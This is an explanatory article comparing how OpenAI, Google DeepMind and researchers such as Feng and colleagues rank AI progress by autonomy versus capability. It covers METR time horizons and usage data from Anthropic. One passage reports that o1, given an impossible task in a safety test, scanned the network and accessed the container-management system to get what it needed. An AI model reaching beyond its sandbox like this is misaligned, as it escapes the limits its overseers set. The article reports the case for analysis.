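# Corporate AGI roadmaps that measure progress by agent autonomy

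## What does it mean to measure AI progress by autonomy?

Several leading AI companies have published roadmaps to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The companies define AGI differently, but their roadmaps all measure progress by AI doing more work with less human involvement. An early stage might be a chatbot that answers questions. A later one might be a system that completes a week-long research project without anyone checking on it along the way. The car industry already has a similar scale, the SAE levels, which run from a car that a person drives unaided to one that never needs a driver.

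Autonomy is only one way to measure AI progress. A company could instead measure how many problems its AI solves, or how often its answers are right, regardless of who supervised the work. A system can do well on autonomy and badly on these other measures, or the reverse, so the terms for them should be used carefully.

### Capability, agency and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do and how well, regardless of how much supervision it has. Researchers usually estimate it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Autonomy is how far the system's developers designed it to work without human involvement, so even a system that performs poorly can be highly autonomous.

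In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy this way and distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, so one can use the term without believing that machines have minds. In practice a system's agency depends heavily on what software it can operate.

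Their example is a program that can use only a calculator, so its agency is low. But if it runs all day in the background of an application, doing large numbers of calculations unsupervised, its autonomy is high. An agent that can use many kinds of software but keeps stopping to ask for its user's view has higher agency and lower autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026) draw the same contrast between office systems in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. One system scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page, but cannot change any official record. Another, which they call a "Supertool", can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a person triggers each step.

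The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and choose which software to use. OpenAI's definition includes independence, so a closely supervised system would barely qualify. A more neutral definition is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Such a system may have a great deal of autonomy or very little.

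The contrast is with a tool-like system, which answers a question or performs one bounded operation when asked, and leaves the planning and the action to the user. A translation program is a simple case. (Engineers also use the word "tool" for the software that an agent operates, such as a web browser. An agent with many tools is not tool-like.)

Researchers disagree about how to define autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an AI agent and treat autonomy as one component of agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Some of this disagreement is only about wording. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction, which makes it sound like a skill a system has, whereas Feng and colleagues treat it as something developers choose.

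### One agent, five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues imagine a single agent and vary only its user's role. Each of the user's five possible roles defines a level of autonomy. The agent runs on a model that can operate a computer through the screen. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares an ordinary computer with its user. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

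When the user is the **operator**, they plan the work, deciding, for example, to read some reports first and look for data afterwards. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code. It carries out a step only when the user asks for it or accepts a suggestion. The work stops when the user stops, so halting the agent is hardly an issue.

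A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. They then work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or starts inventing references, the user can take over its work at any moment.

When the user becomes a **consultant**, the agent plans the project and does nearly all of it, but checks in along the way to ask, for example, whether the plan is right, which literature deserves a closer look, or whether the references are reliable. The user can pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may no longer be able to take over the work or edit the output by hand. Instead, the user requests changes, much as they would from a human contractor.

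An **approver** hears from the agent only when something blocks it, such as needing a password or sign-off on a consequential action. The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments, chooses its own datasets and runs its own analysis. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks for a yes or no, whereas it would ask a consultant an open question about what the report should look like. Refusing approval is the user's main way to stop things, and Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged user will approve anything.

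When the user is an **observer**, the agent takes a request and returns a finished report with code and figures. The agent makes every decision and works around every obstacle. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch that ends everything, but cannot correct its course. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think such agents might be justified when the material is so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors, or when the agent runs in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world.

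A strong model is useful at all five levels, and the example doesn't imply that the observer gets the best report. Small errors can accumulate over many steps when nobody is there to catch them, and a user who wants to learn the subject would do better as an operator or collaborator.

### Who decides how autonomous an agent is?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. Even with fixed capabilities and a fixed setting, the developer still has to choose when the agent asks, when it waits and what the user can override. Greater capability therefore doesn't automatically lead to greater autonomy. Google DeepMind's researchers had already taken a similar view in their levels of AGI.

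Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, reach much the same conclusion from inside ExxonMobil. They point out that firms routinely require employees to get a manager's approval for things they are able to do alone. In their framework, an AI agent's capability rating sets the maximum autonomy it can be given, and a risk assessment is then used to choose a permitted level at or below that maximum. They expect most real applications to sit at the lowest three of the five permitted levels, where people still do the work themselves or supervise it.

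Safin and Balta explain that the ceiling exists because the more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person gets to correct its mistakes, so the agent has to be reliable on its own at everything it has the power to do. A developer who wants an agent with wide powers and little supervision therefore needs a better model, and changing the interface can't substitute for one. In the autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose, an evaluator first runs the agent with no user. The agent counts as fully autonomous if it passes a set threshold, and if it fails, the evaluator adds increasing human help until it passes. The test finds the most autonomy the agent can sustain, which depends largely on capability, though the developer might still sell the agent with an approval step at every turn.

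An agent's autonomy also depends on its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of real use, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires users to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly shape how much autonomy an agent has in practice. The data come from one company studying its own product, and most of the work was programming, where mistakes are comparatively easy to spot.

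The same study gives a reason people confuse capability with autonomy. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Capability and autonomy are separate but often rise together, so a company tracking one can easily mistake it for the other.

### Skill, hours and jobs

A company can measure progress toward an autonomy milestone by how difficult the work is, how long the AI runs unattended, or how large a piece of human labour it replaces. Announcements tend not to distinguish between these, and the most famous measurement in the field shows how easy it is to confuse them.

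METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In simplified form:

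P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. The success rate on individual tasks near that length can differ from one half. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

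A model's time horizon measures its skill by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Many people read a five-hour horizon as five hours of independent work, but the model would normally finish such a task much faster than a person.

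Hours are an uneven measure even of skill. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

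Unattended running time is a different quantity, which Anthropic has measured directly in Claude Code. The median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That is still well short of METR's five hours, partly because users interrupt and the agent pauses to ask questions, and partly because the two numbers measure different things. Running time can fall as AI improves, since a better model may finish the same job sooner, so a milestone of "works alone for a day" would reward a slow agent.

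The last option is to name the human task, job or organisation that AI replaces. OpenAI has used the last two. One of its goals is an "automated research intern", and the highest of its five levels is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Such milestones are vivid but much harder to check. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the people timed on them had little background, like new hires. Most jobs involve other people, accumulated context and results that no program can score.

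The difference shows in tasks that require judgment. One task in METR's November tests was designing new AI evaluations, which is work its own staff do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Job titles also imply authority, even when they are used to describe ability. Zheng and colleagues aim to separate ability from permission, yet they illustrate their capability scale with roles that rise from tool and assistant to senior operator and plant manager. A plant manager has the authority to run a plant, which even a highly skilled senior operator lacks. An intern, by contrast, has a supervisor, so an AI that replaces one could still be working under close direction.

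The choice of measure affects how tool-like systems score. A program that answers a hard chemistry question in one go can pass a test of skill, but it can never pass a test of how many hours it can work unattended, because it stops after one operation. Milestones framed as jobs also tend to favor autonomous systems over tools, since most jobs include deciding what to do next.

OpenAI, Google (with its AI lab, Google DeepMind) and Anthropic have all described future AI progress at least partly in terms of autonomy. Do such milestones favour agents over tool-like systems, both in what the companies count as progress and in what they build?

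## What are OpenAI's five levels?

OpenAI's five levels are a list of increasingly powerful kinds of AI, from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. The company's leaders drew up the list to track progress towards AGI and presented it to staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported on the list two days later, according to PYMNTS.

### What OpenAI confirmed

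Most public knowledge of the levels goes back to that article, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that executives told staff at the meeting that the company was on the first level and close to the second. According to an anonymous source, OpenAI's leaders also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4, then one of the company's main models, that they thought displayed something like human reasoning. In response, the spokesperson said only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities internally.

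OpenAI executives and other senior leaders wrote the levels and considered them a work in progress. They planned to show the levels to investors and other outsiders, and said they might change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

There are three versions of what the levels mean. Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each level, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* reprinted. Bloomberg's own article described some of the levels more fully. In November 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went through the list in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), an interview with Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investment firm.

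| OpenAI Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article | Altman's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in 2024 | Chatbots |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving on a par with a person who has a doctorate but no tools | Reasoners, which arrived with the o1 model |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user | Longer tasks, with many interactions and requests for help when needed |
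| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with innovations | Something like a scientist, who explores a poorly understood phenomenon for a long time |
| 5. Organisations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | The same | The same kind of work at the scale of a company, which he called "slightly amorphous" |

The versions differ most on agents and innovators. A program that books a restaurant table meets the document's definition of an agent because it takes an action, but it falls far short of several days of work. A chatbot that suggests a useful experiment has aided in invention, but few people would call it a scientist. No version includes a test or a pass mark, so OpenAI's executives could decide for themselves when the company had reached a level.

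In July 2024 Axios warned that AI companies might be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. In September Altman said that o1, a new model that works through a problem before answering, had taken OpenAI to the start of the second level (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024). In November he told Tan that OpenAI thought it had reached the second level. Both times, he gave no threshold that o1 had passed, which rather supports Axios' warning.

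### What changes at each step?

Axios also compared the levels to the scales used for self-driving cars. Each step up those scales gives more of the driving to the car. OpenAI's levels have no common task, and what they measure changes from one level to the next.

The step from Chatbots to Reasoners is an increase in skill. The user might type the same question into the same text box and get a better answer. Bloomberg's description makes this clear by comparing the AI with a person working only from their own head. A reasoner can therefore be a purely tool-like system.

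At the Agents level, the measure becomes how long a system can work unattended and whether its actions affect anything outside the conversation. The definitions don't require an agent's work to be harder than a reasoner's. "Several days" most naturally means running time, though it could also mean how long the work would take a person, which is what METR's time horizons measure.

The third level is the only one explicitly about autonomy, but it doesn't require full autonomy. Altman describes agents that ask people for help when they need it, so the user could still be a consultant or an approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme. In July 2024, Axios remarked that OpenAI's levels didn't mention AI becoming autonomous, meaning acting on its own initiative without human direction. That was fair, since the agents Bloomberg described act on behalf of a user. But the third level clearly includes autonomy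 in the weaker sense of working without a person's involvement, and in September Axios described it as AI that "can act as an independent agent".

OpenAI defines Innovators, its Level 4, by their output, which has to be new. The definition doesn't specify how closely a person supervises the work, and the document's phrase "aid in invention" implies that the system is helping a person. Under this wording, a Level 4 system could need more human involvement than a Level 3 one.

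The last level, Organisations, is named after what the AI would replace. Organisations divide up work, check it and decide what to do next, so AI that did all of this would presumably need a lot of autonomy. A person could still be in charge of it. Altman and Tan talked about companies with a single employee, or "one person plus 10,000 GPUs" (the chips that run AI models), and that person could set the goals and approve the big decisions. *The future of the firm*, an essay by Asirvatham and Mokski, describes AI entering the organisation chart "beneath, beside, and between us", so people remain in the chart too. Both work at OpenAI, but the essay gives their own views.

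Only one of the five levels is about autonomy, though most readers will assume that the two levels above it require autonomy too.

### Could AI innovate without being an agent?

Altman described the list to Tan as "our best guess roughly of the order of things". It is a forecast, and the levels don't logically have to arrive in that order. Lots of people can work independently for days without being able to solve problems at doctorate level. Most taxi firms have never invented anything, so AI could in principle do an organisation's work without being an innovator.

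The better argument for placing reasoning before agents is that it makes agents easier to build. Altman said in September 2024 that the most exciting thing about the second level was that "it enables level three relatively quickly". An agent has to make a plan and then change it when something breaks, and a model that reasons well should be better at both.

OpenAI presented o1 as a reasoner, but when the model had software to operate in one of the company's own safety tests, it behaved much like an agent, in a somewhat worrying way. Its task was to exploit a weakness in software running inside a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer. The container had stopped running, so the task was impossible as set. The model scanned the network, got access to the system that managed the containers and found the information it needed there.

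The argument is weaker for the next step, and Altman himself had doubts about it. He told Tan that he used to expect the jump from agents to innovators to be much harder than the one before, and to need "medium-sized or larger new ideas". Then, at a Y Combinator hackathon with o1, a computer-aided design software start-up called Camfer built a system that repeatedly improved the design of an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. The first design couldn't fly, but the final one had a competitive amount of lift. Altman said this and a few other demonstrations had convinced him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" out of existing models by using them creatively. He still described agents as something to come, so by his account some innovation was already possible without them.

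A hackathon demonstration is thin evidence, however. A much better test came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is easy to state. Place n points on a flat surface, and ask how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart. Points arranged in a suitable square grid give about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

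pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly more than n. Mathematicians generally believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that could, with a polynomial improvement, which means roughly n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ greater than zero.

This is a new discovery by any standard, though people did part of the work. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, or at least the collection of Erdős problems on which they were testing the model, and the model produced the proof. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics, aimed at this problem or connected to a system for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it and why it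 mattered.

The model must have done a lot of planning in its reasoning without guidance. But people chose what it should work on, judged whether the result was right, and decided what to do with it. The model didn't need to spend days taking actions on anyone's behalf. It looks like a reasoner that produced an innovator's output while skipping the agent level in between.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because finding a proof takes only thought, and other people can check it afterwards. A chemist has to run experiments and use the results to choose the next one. AI that did the same would need to act in the world over a long period, which is how Altman described innovators. The order of the levels may therefore hold for laboratory science but not for mathematics.

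If innovation comes after agents, as the list implies, a company that wants AI to make discoveries has a reason to build agents first. That reason is weaker if strong tool-like systems can also make discoveries, at least in fields where most of the work is thinking.

### The charter's definition of AGI

OpenAI included autonomy in its definition of AGI long before it had the five levels. Its April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a tool-like system could not qualify, however good its answers were.

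OpenAI has not always included the second part. *The OpenAI Mission*, by co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead, which is still close to the charter's wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* departs much further from it, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Under that definition, a system that only answered questions could count as AGI.

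The charter's definition doesn't match any of the five levels. OpenAI Level 5 sounds closest, but AI that met it by running an insurance company might be useless at most other work. Conversely, agents that outperformed people in most jobs would meet the definition even if they never invented anything and no one had arranged them into an organisation.

The day after Bloomberg's story, Sharon Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the term AGI appeared nowhere in the tiers, even though OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. She asked whether AGI would arrive at the fifth level, the fourth, or a sixth that OpenAI had yet to announce.

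Altman's answer, in effect, was that the omission was deliberate. He told Tan that AGI had become a "badly overloaded word" that people used in many different ways, and that the levels were meant to describe the stages instead. That's a sensible reason to avoid the word in conversation, but OpenAI couldn't avoid it in its contracts, and this was the convincing part of Goldman's criticism.

### Why the definition was worth money

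Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, but its licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Goldman quoted OpenAI's terms, which let its board decide when the company had reached AGI. She suspected that vagueness suited OpenAI, because it could claim steady progress up the levels and then suddenly announce, to its own advantage, that it had reached AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a more concrete test for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report by The Information on a 2023 agreement between them. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, around $100 billion. Because the test measured profit rather than autonomy or intelligence, a sufficiently popular chatbot could have passed it.

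In June 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had also written, but not released, a paper called *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*. According to Wired's sources, the relationship with Microsoft was one of the reasons. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect the partnership. Whatever the true reason, if OpenAI had published detailed criteria that put its best models on the lower levels, Microsoft could have quoted them against any declaration of AGI.

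The issue then lost most of its importance. Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a further change that made its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI never made the surprise declaration that Goldman imagined, and after April it had much less to gain from one.

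### Do the top levels describe superintelligence?

Another possible objection is that the list goes well past human-level AI and OpenAI doesn't acknowledge this. The upper levels seem to describe superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds in many fields. Even a reasoner with doctorate-level skill would work far faster than a person with a doctorate and know about many more subjects. An innovator would come up with things that no human had thought of. AI that replaced an organisation would be more capable than any single person, because organisations can do things that no individual can.

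This is partly right, because OpenAI's Level 5 covers a very wide range of capability. Both a corner shop and a maker of advanced computer chips are organisations. AI that could do everything the chipmaker's staff do, across all their specialisms, would be superhuman by any reasonable comparison with an individual, while AI that could run the shop might be no more capable than the shopkeeper.

The argument about innovators is weaker, because people invent things all the time without being superhuman. The document also requires only that the AI aid in invention. But the objection does show that the top two levels don't specify how capable an AI must be, so they are poor measures of how close OpenAI is to AGI or any other goal.

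### Does OpenAI still use the levels?

OpenAI apparently doesn't use the five levels as its main public measure of progress. Altman used the numbers freely in 2024, but *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which OpenAI published that November, describes the company's progress without mentioning them. It says that AI had gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and that OpenAI expected systems that could do days or weeks of human work soon. It also predicts "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, though the Erdős result, six months after publication, was already considerably more significant than the prediction for 2026.

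Other statements from the period follow the same pattern. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave target dates for AI that could work at the level of a research intern and then for a more advanced AI researcher. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* covered a 2026 note in which Altman and Pachocki wrote about OpenAI entering a "third phase". The headline quotes Altman, and his remark fits awkwardly with the five levels, which end with AI doing the work of entire organisations.

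The term AGI, which the levels were supposed to replace, has come back into use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, Brockman, by then the company's president, said he personally believed it had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether they agreed. Asked if this was a formal declaration, he told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted by Siegler).

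The measures that replaced the levels are more precise, since researchers can at least time how long a task takes a person. They also put more weight on long tasks and human jobs. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that AI could discover new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective". A target such as an AI research intern measures progress toward autonomous discovery much better than progress toward making people more effective.

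## How does Google DeepMind separate capability from autonomy?

Google DeepMind's researchers rate capability and autonomy on two separate scales. In their view, an AI system could count as AGI, or even superintelligence, while people supervised everything it did. The idea comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper usually called *Levels of AGI*. They posted it in November 2023, eight months before OpenAI's five levels became public. They presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

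### A grid for capability

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. The most relevant here is that a definition should count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. If AGI meant replacing a certain share of workers, a system with all the necessary skills might fail to qualify because a law or a safety concern kept it from being deployed. They think the charter's definition has this problem. They also note that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value.

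Google DeepMind's grid rates AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Above the lowest levels, the grid compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is judged against that of literate, fluent adults.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
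|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs done by people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
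| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The ratings date from September 2023. A system's overall rating depends on how well it does at most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" could be superhuman at a few. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches what most people have meant by AGI, while the charter's definition is closer to Exceptional AGI.

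Systems that work as tools can rank very high on this grid. AlphaFold is in the top row, although it performs one bounded task and leaves the rest of the research to scientists. The general column doesn't require a system to work unattended either, though it does require metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. A program that only answered questions could in principle reach the top level, but it would never count as an agent on OpenAI's list.

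### Six levels of autonomy

Autonomy has its own table, whose levels describe ways for people and AI to work together. For each level, Morris and colleagues estimate how capable an AI must be before the arrangement is possible or likely to succeed, and list some of the risks it would introduce.

| DeepMind Autonomy Level | Who does what | Capability needed | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None | Existing risks only |
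| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Possible with Emerging Narrow AI, likely with Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
| 2. Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Possible with Competent Narrow AI, likely with Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Possible with Emerging AGI, likely with Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
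| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Possible with Exceptional Narrow AI, likely with Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Likely with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

A search engine is a tool in this sense, and a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. Someone who trains at chess by playing against a program and analysing its games is using it as a collaborator. Narrow systems generally need higher performance than general ones to reach the same autonomy level, because general systems are uneven. One that is only Emerging overall may be much better at the user's particular task.

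Google DeepMind's central claim is that greater capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". A system's capability limits which autonomy levels are available, and designers and users choose among those levels. The right choice may be well below the maximum. Suppose a school has access to an Expert AGI, which would make DeepMind Autonomy Levels 0 to 3 available, and probably Level 4. With no change in the system's capability, the school could let teachers consult it about lesson plans, let pupils practise French with it as a collaborator, and ban it from exams.

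If capability and autonomy are separate, a company can report progress in capability without making its products any more autonomous, and a regulator can't tell how risky a product is from its capability score, because much of the risk comes from how people use it.

Morris and colleagues also defend the choice to use no AI at all, whether for education, enjoyment, assessment or safety. In their driving example, even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, learners and examiners will still need ordinary cars for practice and tests, and some people will enjoy driving. Someone may also have to take the wheel when extreme weather stops the sensors from working. Only the safety argument gets weaker as the technology gets more reliable. A driving test, for example, is meant to show what the person can do, however good self-driving cars become.

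### One coding agent on three scales

A programmer might ask a coding agent of the kind available in 2026 to add a feature. The agent spends several hours writing and testing code, and stops for approval only before risky steps, such as deleting data or changing the version that customers use.

| Scheme | Best fit | Why | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Levels | Level 3 of 5, Agents | It takes actions for a user | Helping to invent something |
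| DeepMind Autonomy Levels | Level 4, on a scale from 0 to 5, Expert | It leads the work, with some human guidance | Working without required approvals |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles | Approver, fourth of 5 | The user hears from it only about blockages and consequential steps | Making the user an observer |

Even the agent's placement on OpenAI's scale depends on which version of the levels one uses. The agent easily meets the definition in OpenAI's document, but its few hours of work fall short of the several days in Bloomberg's description.

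The agent's placement on DeepMind's autonomy scale is the least certain. The agent does nothing until the programmer asks, which fits the wording for Consultant. It could also fit Level 5, since Morris and colleagues expect even a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult people. Expert still seems the best fit, because the agent decides what to do next for hours at a time but can't take risky steps without permission.

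The frameworks use the same words differently, which can mislead readers. "Agent" is the middle level of OpenAI's list and the top level of DeepMind's, while Feng and colleagues use the word for systems at all five of their levels. "Consultant" is even more confusing because it refers to the AI in DeepMind's table and to the user in Feng and colleagues' scheme. DeepMind's consultant level has less autonomy than collaboration, while Feng and colleagues' has more, because the AI has taken over most of the work.

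The schemes differ more when the product changes. If the programmer turns off the approval requests, they become an observer, and the agent arguably reaches DeepMind Autonomy Level 5, but its OpenAI Level stays the same. If the approvals stay on but a better model lets the agent help invent new algorithms, the agent could qualify for OpenAI Level 4, while its levels under the other two schemes would not change.

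The coding agent rates lower on a fourth scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the car industry's levels to grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5. The agent almost exactly fits A.3, or intermediate autonomy, which describes a system that does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions.

### Does the separation hold?

The obvious weakness of DeepMind's autonomy table is that it is still a single ascending scale. Nearly every step up requires more capability, and the top level is "Agent". The word "unlock" also makes higher autonomy sound like a reward. Someone who saw only the table could easily conclude that the lower levels are for weaker AI, which is the opposite of what Morris and colleagues argue. They endorse the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that high automation and high human control can coexist, but a single scale has no place for a system with both.

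The autonomy table also seems to reflect capability. "Expert" names both a performance level and an autonomy level. The example for DeepMind's Autonomy Level 4 is using AI to advance scientific discovery, for instance in protein folding, which presumably refers to AlphaFold or something like it. But a scientist who submits a protein sequence and gets back a predicted structure is still leading the work, which is much closer to using AI as a tool or a consultant. AlphaFold's high skill may have made it look more autonomous than it is.

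The capability requirements are predictions, and one of them has held up poorly. The only example of DeepMind Autonomy Level 5 is an autonomous AI personal assistant, which Morris and colleagues marked as "not yet unlocked" and expected to need at least Exceptional AGI. By 2026, companies were selling products they described in much the same way. Yet *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely by Google DeepMind researchers, still treated even Competent AGI as a future milestone, on the grounds that existing models were superhuman in many respects but not general enough.

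The prediction has a reasonable defence. Morris and colleagues use "unlocking" a level to mean that people can successfully deploy and adopt AI in that role. Their idea of a fully autonomous AI also includes behaving as people intend without constant oversight. A product can be on sale without meeting that standard, and an assistant that has to ask before spending money might belong at DeepMind Autonomy Level 4 anyway. But this defence makes the prediction very hard to test, since one can always reclassify a product that seems to contradict it. Accepting the defence also means conceding that companies can sell a level of autonomy before their AI is good enough for it. The requirements are therefore best read as advice about when autonomy is likely to work well, rather than as forecasts of when companies will offer it.

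Morris and colleagues did not provide a benchmark for the grid. They thought building one was too complex for one group and needed a wider range of perspectives, so they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks. Until someone builds such a test, placing a system on the grid requires judgement. The autonomy levels have no test either, though evaluators can learn a good deal about a product's autonomy by checking which steps need approval.

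### How general is general?

Kasirzadeh and Google DeepMind's Gabriel object to dividing systems into narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. Their scale runs from G.0, for a system with no useful ability, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo gets G.1 because it plays one game, and a Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because it handles the related tasks involved in driving. Both would be narrow in DeepMind's grid. ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3 because it works across quite different domains.

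I expect few people would defend a strict binary between narrow and general AI, and the grid doesn't fit one neatly. It lists language models twice, as Emerging AGI and as Competent Narrow AI for tasks such as short essays. Morris and colleagues also define generality as a range of tasks, which is a matter of degree. The classification still has practical consequences. The coding agent needs Exceptional performance before DeepMind Autonomy Level 4 is possible if it counts as narrow, but Expert performance makes that level likely if it counts as general.

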